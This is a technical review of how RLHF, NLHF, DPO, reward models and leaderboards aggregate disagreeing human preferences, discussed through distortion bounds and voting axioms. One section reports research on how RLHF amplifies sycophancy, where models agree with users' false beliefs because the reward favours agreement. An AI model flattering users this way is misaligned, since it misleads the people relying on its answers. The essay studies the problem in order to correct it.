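Suppose $\kappa$ is 4.6, and 10.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The other 89.5% get 0.05 from every ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The special response then has an average utility of about 0.105, compared with about 0.045 for each ordinary response.

The small group picks the special response 99% of the time and the large group picks it 44% of the time, so overall the special response wins half its comparisons. The ordinary responses also tie with each other. The data therefore look the same whichever response is special, and a method can do no better than picking at random. With many responses, it will nearly always pick an ordinary one and deliver less than half of the achievable average.

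As the large group's utility shrinks and the number of responses grows, the loss approaches

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large. At $\kappa = 4.6$ it is about 2.34, so no method can guarantee more than 43% of the best average.

The proof covers every method if each annotator makes only one comparison. With several comparisons per annotator, a method could use patterns within each person's answers. The bound still holds for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF without a KL limit and NLHF.

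The bound is better when annotators are less reliable. At $\kappa = 1$, people pick the best response over the worst only 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. When choices are this noisy, the share of people who pick a response rises almost in proportion to how much they value it, and the noise averages out with unlimited data. When choices are very consistent, people nearly always pick the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only mildly, so the comparisons show little beyond the order in which people rank the responses.

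### Why NLHF reaches the bound

NLHF's guarantee matches this bound exactly, and the proof is short. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a person's chance of picking the better response exceeds one half by at least 0.490 times the utility gap and at most 1.149 times the gap. Averaging over people gives

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; 1.149\,U(x) - 0.490\,U(y),$$

where $U$ is average utility. NLHF's output wins at least half the time against any rival that stays within the same KL limit. One such rival is the model with the highest average utility. Putting NLHF's output in place of $x$ and that rival in place of $y$ makes the left side at least zero, so the rival's average utility is at most 1.149/0.490, or about 2.34, times NLHF's.

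This holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of choosing the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of coming up. It also holds for NLHF with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but NLHF's output is then compared with the best model that is no further from the reference model than that output is. A heavy penalty makes this standard easy to meet. A method that always returned the reference model would get a perfect score because it would be compared only with itself.

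RLHF has no such guarantee, since it scores responses by their record against whatever else the annotators saw. When developers draw the two responses in a pair independently and set no KL limit, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues could only show that it was at most about $\kappa^2/4$. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, brought this upper bound down to exactly twice NLHF's guarantee, which is an improvement except when $\kappa$ is small. The two papers' formulas together give these values:

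| $\kappa$ | Best response beats worst | NLHF | RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 4.61 | 7.28 to 9.21 |

The NLHF column also shows the smallest worst-case loss that any method can achieve. Halpern and colleagues recommend comparing RLHF's loss with this minimum. At high sharpness, about half of RLHF's loss is unavoidable.

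Gölz and colleagues also apply the RLHF results to DPO, since they treat the two methods as equivalent. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the two methods can have different optima when a condition behind that equivalence fails, so the figures are less certain for DPO as developers run it.

### How a KL limit makes RLHF worse

The following version of Gölz and colleagues' construction uses $\kappa = 4.6$ and three responses:

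| | Utility for 4% of users | Utility for 96% of users | Average utility | Wins against *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.192 | 4.4% |
| *y* | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| *z* | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | – |

Nearly everyone prefers *z*, and RLHF without a KL limit would produce it. But suppose the reference model outputs *x* and *y* about half the time each and almost never outputs *z*. The limit lets training move all the probability to either *x* or *y*, but doesn't let it make *z* noticeably likely. The outcome then depends on how the reward model ranks *x* and *y*.

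If 98% of the responses that annotators see are versions of *z*, almost every comparison involving *x* or *y* is against *z*. Each member of the majority prefers *z* so clearly that *x* beats it only 1.5 percentage points more often than *y* does. Each member of the small group picks *y* over *z* 99% of the time but is indifferent between *x* and *z*, and this 49-point advantage is enough to put *y* ahead overall. RLHF therefore moves nearly all the probability to *y* and yields about a fifth of the average utility of *x*.

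In a direct comparison, *x* beats *y* by 69 to 31. NLHF uses that result and picks *x*. The result has little effect on the reward model because the pair is so rare in the data.

The possible loss grows exponentially with $\kappa$, because a smaller and smaller group is enough to put *y* ahead. At $\kappa = 9.2$, RLHF can lose a factor of more than 300 in the same kind of example, while NLHF is still guaranteed to lose no more than a factor of 4.61.

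All of this depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference model tends to give. Developers often generate the responses from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. The exponential result is a good reason not to reuse comparisons of another model's responses, but it is weak evidence about training on comparisons of the reference model's own responses.

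RLHF's loss has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Suppose there are three equally large groups, and the first response gives each group 1/3. The second gives one group nothing and the other two about 0.49 each. Its average is slightly lower, but it narrowly beats the first response with 50.7% of the votes. Each further response takes everything from the group that has the most and divides less than that amount between the other two. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the averages begin 0.333, 0.326, 0.308, 0.270 and continue towards zero, though each response narrowly beats the one before. If annotators almost always compare neighbours in this sequence, the fit ranks the last and worst response first. A developer who only tested new responses against the current favourite would collect data in roughly this pattern.

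### What a count of axioms misses

NLHF violates monotonicity because it compares each response with the model's own output. This comparison also gives NLHF its welfare guarantee, by ensuring that it never loses on average to a better alternative. DPO is monotonic because it assigns each response a fixed strength, but fixed strengths don't provide this guarantee.

Proportional Borda with a fixed weight per point passed the tests of monotonicity, involvement and commutativity, which neither DPO nor NLHF did. It would still choose *y* over *x* in the example above if annotators compared every pair among 100 responses, 98 of them versions of *z*. Wins against *z* count toward its scores just as they do in RLHF.

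Random dictatorship, which returns a random annotator's top choice, is a more extreme case. It satisfies anonymity, Pareto optimality, monotonicity, both involvement axioms and consistency, and it is strategyproof. But Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses. For example, suppose everyone gets a utility of 0.01 from one of 20 responses and nothing from the rest. At $\kappa = 4.6$ their choices are nearly random, so random dictatorship returns the useful response only about 5% of the time, and people get on average about 1/19 of the utility it would give them. With unlimited comparisons, a small majority would favor that response, and NLHF would choose it.

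Following majorities doesn't guarantee that people end up better off either. Copeland's rule always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and Borda's rule doesn't always do so, but Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for both. They also show that any rule that picks a single response from majority results, or from rounded margins, loses at least about $5\kappa/8$ in the worst case. Maximal lotteries lose only about $\kappa/2$, partly because they can randomise.

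Which axioms a method breaks matters more to people's welfare than how many it breaks, but a tally treats all violations as equal. Violating Pareto optimality makes everyone worse off, because the method chooses *y* when everyone values *x* more. Monotonicity compares the outputs for two different preference profiles, so a method can violate it and still give people a good response in both.

Distortion is also an unreliable way to compare voting rules, because the ranking it gives depends on how people choose. In the classical theory, people always pick the option they value more. Borda's and Copeland's rules then have unlimited distortion, and the best deterministic rule is plurality, which picks the option with the most first choices and is notorious for letting spoilers decide elections. Alipour and Goyal find nearly the opposite when choices are noisy. With enough options, plurality's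 distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, while the distortion of Borda's and Copeland's rules grows only in proportion to $\kappa$.

### Calculating welfare person by person

Distortion describes a method's worst case. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues calculate each person's welfare under a particular model. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, and each person values an option by a weighted sum of its features. A person's welfare is zero if the model does no better for them than flipping a coin.

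The model's *impact* is a list with one number per feature:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big],$$

where $p_z$ is the probability that the model picks the first option in choice $z$, and $\alpha_z$ is the first option's features minus the second's. Person $n$'s welfare is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, where $\theta_n$ lists that person's weights. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, called the *impact space*. Finding the model with the highest average welfare therefore becomes a linear program, and so does finding it under limits on harm.

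Suppose half the choices are between a detailed and a brief answer, and half are between an accurate and an inaccurate one. Annotator A has a weight of 3 on detail and 1 on accuracy, while B has −1 on detail and 1 on accuracy. Both want accurate answers, so only the level of detail is in dispute:

| | Detailed answers | A's welfare | B's welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
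| Highest average, with a floor of 0.1 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The floor works by giving more weight in the average to people who would otherwise fall below it. Here B gets three times A's weight. Developers could set the floor at zero, so that nobody does worse than a coin flip, or at the highest level that everyone can reach at the same time.

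Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but it doesn't account for A caring three times as much about detail. A single model can reproduce the welfare effects of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as developers like, by randomising its answers, so developers need not train a separate model for each person. Under the classical theorems on strategic voting, few rules are strategyproof when preferences are unrestricted, but more are when preferences are weighted sums. In this setting, a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice by a separate vote and an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely. People gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the direction of each vote counts.

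The loss of welfare can be unlimited. If one annotator in ten has a weight of 50 on detail and the others have a weight of −1, always giving detailed answers produces an average welfare of about 1.0 from these choices. Random dictatorship gives detailed answers only 10% of the time, and its average is −0.8.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that when a model faces the kinds of choices it trained on, RLHF has the same welfare effects as picking a random annotator for each choice and following that person's answer. Their version of RLHF picks options with the probabilities the reward model predicts, so it leaves out the amplification that a small $\beta$ causes.

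### The measured cost of strategyproofness

The team then estimated each participant's weights from that person's own choices in four datasets. In one, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people connected with a food charity chose which recipients should get donations. The third has 2,387 annotators comparing language-model responses, and the fourth is Moral Machine, a large survey about trolley problems. Random dictatorship lost these shares of the highest achievable average welfare:

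| | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the majority's share minus the minority's, so 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17. Random dictatorship lost more welfare when people disagreed more. Participants in the kidney and food studies mostly agreed on whether a feature was good or bad but differed on how much it mattered. The other two datasets had more direct conflict. None of the four datasets had the extreme pattern that makes the loss unlimited.

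These losses are probably larger than strategyproofness requires. Deciding each choice by simple majority is strategyproof in the same framework, and it loses welfare only when the majority's option has the lower average utility. Random dictatorship loses welfare even when the majority's option has the higher average utility, because it sometimes follows a member of the minority.

The trolley figure also rests on poor estimates. The fitted weights predicted only 60% of participants' held-out choices, and their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 for a coin flip. Errors in the weights make people seem to disagree more than they do, which may have inflated the figure. The linear assumption seems less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, predictions clearly improved only for kidney allocation, and even there, acting as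 if preferences were linear would reduce welfare by just 1.1%.

On the language-model data, some annotators did worse than a coin flip under RLHF, random dictatorship and the model with the highest average. A welfare floor removed this harm but left everyone else worse off. Most of that loss came from accommodating a few people with unusual preferences.

### What average utility takes for granted

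Adding up people's utilities requires a common scale, which comparisons between responses don't provide. Suppose one annotator's responses differ by 0.4 in utility and their sharpness is 4.6, while another's differ by 0.2 and their sharpness is 9.2. Both prefer the higher-utility response equally often, though the first has twice as much at stake. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone the same sharpness, $\kappa$. The impact experiments infer strength of preference from consistency, so a careful annotator can appear to have strong preferences. Most axioms don't need a common scale, which is an advantage when utilities can't be compared between people.

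The worst cases may also be rare, and some are less serious than the ratio suggests. Random dictatorship's factor of 19 came from a population in which the best response was worth only 0.01 to anyone. Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare with held-out ratings. NLHF's average loss was a factor of 1.28 even for the group it served worst. But choosing among coffees is an easy test, since people are unlikely to find any of them morally unacceptable.

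Average utility can be high even when some users get nothing. A response worth 1 to 90% of users and 0 to the rest has a higher average than one worth 0.8 to everybody. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) criticises RLHF and DPO for vastly overrepresenting majorities, and reports that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.01$, a majority of 51% gets its response 98% of the time. Distortion doesn't penalise this, because always siding with the 51% maximises average utility if both sides care equally. Gölz and colleagues themselves call a high average necessary but not sufficient.

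Brodkey and colleagues address part of this problem with a method that gives different groups different mixtures of responses, based on what a service knows about its users. Each group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single mixture for that group. Groups may overlap, so the method must find one mixture for each user that satisfies the guarantees of all their groups. In the coffee experiment, it reduced the worst group's loss from 1.28 to 1.08. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows it, the loss almost disappears. However, developers have to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. The 10.5% in the opening example would still lose out if nothing in their accounts distinguished them from other users.

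## Why does RLHF work in practice if it fails these axioms?

RLHF works in practice largely because annotators often agree. If more than two thirds of annotators rank one of three responses first, Borda's rule always picks it, because it averages more than four thirds of a win per annotator and every rival averages less than that. The running example misses this threshold because only 60% rank *a* first. The threshold rises to three quarters with four responses and eight ninths with nine, but a clearly better answer can still pass it.

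Xiao and colleagues propose another explanation. Developers usually pay for one label per comparison instead of holding a vote. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with such labels, the standard fit satisfies two of the majority axioms.

### One label per pair

The theorem assumes that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may handle different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. If one response beats all the others in the recorded labels, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first, as Condorcet consistency requires. If the labels form a complete ranking, the fit returns that ranking, as pairwise majority consistency requires.

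The proof uses the Borda result. Every pair has one comparison, so the fit ranks responses by their number of wins. Among $n$ responses, one that beats all the others has $n-1$ wins, and the others have at most $n-2$ because each lost to it, so it ranks first. If the labels form a ranking, the win counts run from $n-1$ down to 0 in the same order. Borda's rule normally differs from majority rule because it gives larger margins more weight, but all the margins are equal when one person decides each contest.

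Pareto optimality still fails. If the labels are *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, all three get the same fitted reward, even though the only person who compared *x* with *y* preferred *x*.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that a finite best fit exists, but none exists when a response never loses, which is the only case in which the theorem guarantees a winner. A small penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$ fixes this without changing the order, but the penalty then determines the size of the reward gaps. For three responses with labels that form a ranking, the gap between neighbours is 1.76 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.39 at 0.01 and 5.25 at 0.001. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, even the smallest gap makes the trained model more than 40 million times as likely to produce the first response as the second, although only one person compared them.

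### The labels and the population

Suppose a developer labels the running example by drawing one annotator at random for each pair. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so *b* always wins that comparison. *a* beats *b* with probability 0.6, and likewise *c*. The recorded Condorcet winner is therefore *a* with probability 0.36 and *b* with probability 0.40. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle and there is no winner.

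The theorem guarantees that training will respect whichever winner the labels contain, even if it differs from the population's Condorcet winner. Here that winner is *a*, and the labels identify it only 36% of the time.

If one annotator labels all three pairs, *a* wins 60% of the time and *b* wins 40%. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a similar procedure, in which each labeler ranked between four and nine responses. When one person supplies the whole ranking, the theorem implies only that the fit reproduces that person's ranking, which amounts to random dictatorship on each prompt.

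The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model has to generalise across prompts. Suppose the data contain thousands of similar questions, each with its own versions of *a*, *b* and *c* and one label per pair. If the model treats these questions alike, it in effect learns from thousands of labels per pair, which favour *a* over both *b* and *c* by 60 to 40, and *b* over *c* every time. The fit then follows the Borda scores again and puts *b* first. The guarantee holds only if the model learns each prompt separately, which would defeat the purpose of a reward model.

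### Majority votes as labels

Developers can also ask several annotators about each pair and record only the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. Xiao and colleagues prove that if annotators rank every response and each response's reward can be set independently, the result satisfies Pareto optimality as well as the majority axioms. Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* beats *y* and every response that *y* beats, so *x* has at least one more win. An and colleagues reach the same rule by changing the loss function instead of the labels.

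According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments label by majority vote. How well this works depends on the number of annotators. The table assumes that developers draw them independently for each pair from a large population with the running example's 60–40 split:

| Annotators per pair | *a* is the recorded winner | *b* is | Nobody is | First after pooling similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
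| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | *b* |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% | *b* |
| 5 | 47% | 32% | 22% | *a* |
| 17 | 64% | 20% | 16% | *a* |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% | *a* |

The last column changes when the small panels favour *a* over each rival more than two thirds of the time. Three annotators per pair are not quite enough, and five are. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* says that cycles become nearly certain as the annotator pool grows, but the theorem it cites is about a growing number of responses. Here more annotators make recorded cycles rarer.)

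Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous preference. They also multiply the cost of labelling. Xiao and colleagues name this cost as the main limitation of their method, and they call the good behaviour of single labels "largely incidental" because developers chose single labels to save money.

### Three criteria for probabilities

A language model produces each response with some probability, so Xiao and colleagues also propose criteria for these probabilities. They give each response a probability proportional to its fitted strength, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model.

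*Preference matching* applies when there are probabilities $\pi$ such that, for every pair *x* and *y*, $\pi(x)/(\pi(x)+\pi(y))$ equals the share of annotators who prefer *x* to *y*. The rule must then return those probabilities. They exist exactly when the Bradley-Terry model describes the pairwise results, and in that case fitting the model finds them.

*Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for responses with symmetrical support, such as the three in a symmetric cycle. The published definition is too loose. Under it, two responses are equivalent if swapping them gives the same profile after relabelling, but relabelling can undo any swap. In a workable version, two responses are equivalent if some relabelling puts one in the other's place and leaves the collection of rankings unchanged. The Bradley-Terry fit meets this version because it does not depend on how the responses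 are labelled.

To test for *group preference matching*, one divides the annotators into groups that the Bradley-Terry model can each describe, finds the matching probabilities for each group, and averages them, weighting each group by its size. Xiao and colleagues allow groups of one, with all the probability on that person's first choice. In the running example, this gives *a* 60% and *b* 40%. The standard fit gives *b* 51%, so it fails this axiom.

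The answer depends on how one forms the groups, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose one annotator ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and another ranks *z*, *y*, *x*. If they form one group, they tie on every pair, so each response gets one third. If each forms a separate group, *x* and *z* get half each and *y* gets nothing. The second answer also violates preference matching, which requires one third each. A method that reproduces the shares of first choices, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, therefore can't satisfy all three criteria.

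### What the proofs assume away

Most proofs about these methods assume that training finds the exact optimum, that data are unlimited, and that each response can have its own reward. For DPO, exact optimisation seems the least troubling of these assumptions, since models trained on single prompts closely matched the formula. It is more troubling for NLHF, where training sometimes produced results far from those predicted. The amount of data matters a lot when people disagree, as the table shows.

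Separate rewards are probably the least realistic assumption. The predictions for DPO became less accurate when one model learned many prompts together. A reward model can also reverse unanimous preferences because its weights are shared. Halpern and colleagues add that reward models must generalise to new prompts and to people who provided no labels, which the Borda theorem doesn't cover.

A further risk is that training exploits a flaw in the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one such flaw, a reward that favours agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing and $q'$ the trained model's. At the exact RLHF optimum,

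$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over the responses that correct the user. For example, suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing responses get 0.2 more reward. Training raises the rate to 34% at $\beta = 1$ and to 76% at $\beta = 0.1$.

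A few wrongly scored responses can be enough to make a model agree with users more often. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing responses have a reward of −0.1 and the other 5% have a reward of 1. Agreement then has the lower average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ training makes it very slightly rarer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rare high scores dominate, and the model agrees 99.8% of the time.

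To see how common the flaw is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions, such as a wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

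This is good evidence that optimisation magnifies whatever behaviour is rewarded. It doesn't show where the flaw comes from. A reward model may score agreement highly because annotators preferred it or because the model can't identify the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues emphasise the annotators, and conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

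The axioms don't prevent flattery when most annotators prefer it to correction, because a Condorcet-consistent method then has to return the flattering response. Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such responses is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, which equals the unwanted 0.2 in the first example. Applying it requires reliably detecting these responses, and they have not tested the minimal penalty in training.

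### Do the labels express preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check whether labels record preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion about.

The paper examines two datasets in which people score AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two pieces of very similar material, it counts the scores as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator scored one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100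 for harm and a reworded version 0.

If a fixed fraction of labels were coin flips, spread evenly over the pairs, every margin would shrink by that fraction, but with enough data neither the majorities nor the Borda order would change. Ghafouri and colleagues find, however, that inconsistency shifts the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

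The filter behind that figure may partly select for strictness, because someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also scores, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person who scores two responses at 60 and 70 one day and 40 and 50 the next is inconsistent on this measure but prefers the same response both times. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

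All of this matters less if developers rely less on human comparisons. When software tests or a proof checker determine the reward, there are no human preferences to combine. Written principles remove some of the disagreement between annotators, but Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody must still combine many people's views into the principles and settle conflicts between them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the shift towards checkable rewards and synthetic data but say, without giving figures, that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Xiao and colleagues base their account of industry practice on OpenAI reports from 2022 and 2023, which are weak evidence about models trained in 2026.

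### Are preferences the right input?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to making preferences the target even when the labels record them accurately. They point out that RLHF annotators mostly judge whether a response meets a standard, such as being harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. On this view, the labels are evidence about the standard the model should follow. For a general assistant, they propose an ideal of good assistance that the people affected by the assistant would negotiate and agree on.

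This weakens the case for judging training methods by voting axioms. Ge and colleagues argued for axioms on the ground that disagreements about values have no correct answer. But if annotators are applying a shared standard, some of them can be wrong, and accuracy matters again. Anonymity also becomes doubtful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. Even unanimity can mislead if no annotator recognises a certain form of discrimination.

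A classic argument for aggregating preferences is itself axiomatic. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a system acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities if the system and the members all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs about the facts, and the system respects every unanimous preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, which annotators seldom report. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers may measure enjoyment, but it doesn't show that the model should generate the stories, because copyright holders might deserve a veto.

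*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while using the system. A model could then satisfy its users by changing what they want. Checking the voting axioms would not reveal this, because they take the resulting preferences as given.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, partly answer such worries, though they don't address Zhi-Xuan and colleagues directly. They define a decision as a profile, a rule and an outcome, and an axiom as any division of decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The profile doesn't have to contain preferences. An axiom can require that enough affected people took part, or forbid certain outcomes regardless of the votes. The copyright veto easily fits this definition, since it forbids the model from reproducing a work if a rights holder objects.

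This freedom can lead to what Abramowitz and Mattei call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Suppose there are only two profiles, and an axiom requires the rule "always return *a*" on the first and the rule "always return *b*" on the second. A developer who follows the axiom returns *a* on the first profile and *b* on the second. But the rule that does this is neither of the two required rules, so both decisions are unacceptable under the same axiom. The paradox can't arise for an axiom that concerns only the rule, or only the profile and outcome.

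The framework shows that axioms don't have to be about preferences. It doesn't show which norms to adopt, because its language can express any norm. People who disagree about responses will often disagree about norms too. Abramowitz and Mattei consider choosing the decision that satisfies the most people's axioms, which is another vote. They show that for some mixtures of axioms, no single rule gets the most acceptance on every profile.

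## Are benchmark scores free of the same problems?

Benchmark scores are not free of these problems, because most of them combine the judgments of many people or the results of many tests and so depend on a voting rule too. Someone who compares RLHF with NLHF by benchmark scores is using one voting rule to choose between two others, usually without having chosen that rule deliberately.

### Accuracy and win rates

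Developers usually score a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training, which is the share in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. When annotators disagree, no reward model can reach 100%. In the running example, if every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking *b*, *a*, *c* agrees with 40% of the judgments on *a* and *b*, 60% of those on *a* and *c*, and all of those on *b* and *c*, so its accuracy is 66.7%. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* scores 73.3%.

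Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments, which is also the most accurate ranking. So a developer who fits several reward models and keeps the most accurate one trains by Borda's rule and selects by Kemeny's.

A common score for a finished language model is its win rate against a fixed baseline. For each prompt, a person or an AI judge compares the model's response with the baseline's and picks the better one. Suppose responses *a*, *b* and *c* come from three different models. With *c* as the baseline, *b* wins 100% of the time and *a* only 60%. But most people prefer *a* to *b*, so with *b* as the baseline, *a* wins 60% of the time and comes out ahead. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore decide which model looks best.

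### Leaderboards

LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous models' responses to their prompt and asks which is better. It fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by their fitted rewards. Gölz and colleagues point out that RLHF uses the same fit, so the top-ranked model is the Borda winner. Their worst-case bounds also apply to the leaderboard. At a choice sharpness of 4.6, the top model could be less than a third as useful to the average user as another model on the list.

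Gölz and colleagues also worry about which pairs users see, because the platform shows new and highly ranked models more often. The platform partly corrects for this. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), the fit divides the weight of each vote by the probability that the platform chose that pair. With enough votes, this has the same effect as comparing every pair equally often, which is the condition for an exact Borda ranking. But adding or withdrawing a model can still reorder the others, just as removing *c* put *a* ahead of *b*.

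Voters also decide for themselves whether to take part. Rodemann and colleagues list several survey errors that don't shrink as the sample grows. The people a survey reaches may differ from the population of interest, those who decline may differ from those who answer, and some respondents tend to pick the first or last option. More votes therefore make the ranking more precise for people who use the site without making it more representative.

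A leaderboard can hide differences between users' preferences even when its voters are perfectly representative. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with six language models, A to F. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. Another population has ten equal groups with ten different rankings, but its pairwise results are identical, so both populations produce the same leaderboard, A to F. Every user in the second population has their favourite among the top three, while for 40% of users in the first, the top three are the models they like least.

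The paper proposes an axiom called *local stability* to rule this out. For every *k*, at most 1/*k* of users may prefer any given model outside the top *k* to every model in it. The 60–40 population violates this axiom at *k* = 3, because 40% of users prefer D to all of the top three and the limit is 33%.

To see whether this could matter in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from LMArena data on 20 leading models. Each user belonged to one of 20 prompt categories, such as coding, and ranked the models with some variation around that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users within a category mostly agreed, the overall ranking failed local stability for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it didn't fail. This is a fairly mild failure, and the users were simulated.

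Two alternative algorithms passed in every setting, but they must choose each user's comparisons as they go, so they can't run on votes already collected. The paper's theorem also does little to explain their success. For rankings, its limit on the share of dissatisfied users is at least 64/*k*, which is more than 100% on a list of 20 models.

### Averages over many tasks

In a benchmark with many tasks, the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give the highest reward to the one correct response out of four. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

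In the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5 across six domains, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a specialised reward model, averages 76.7. But the specialised model scores higher in four of the six. The domains range from 102 to 495 prompts, and if each prompt counted equally, the specialised model would also lead by 83.0 to 80.4. All three ways of combining the scores are defensible, but they don't all favour the same model.

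Other benchmarks ignore the sizes of the scores and use the *mean win rate*, which is how often a model beats a random rival on a random task. According to *Beyond Arrow*, this produces the Borda ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's theorem to such benchmarks and find that independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that fails. In their example, nine tasks rank three models, here called X, Y and Z, and then a fourth model, N, enters:

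| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

Before N is added, X and Y tie with 10 wins each. Afterwards, Y leads X by 19 to 16 (the paper misprints 16 as 17). N does worse than Y on every task, yet adding it breaks the tie in Y's favour.

Zhang and Hardt looked for the worst such changes in eleven real benchmarks. They kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the subset of the rest that would most change the order at the top. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

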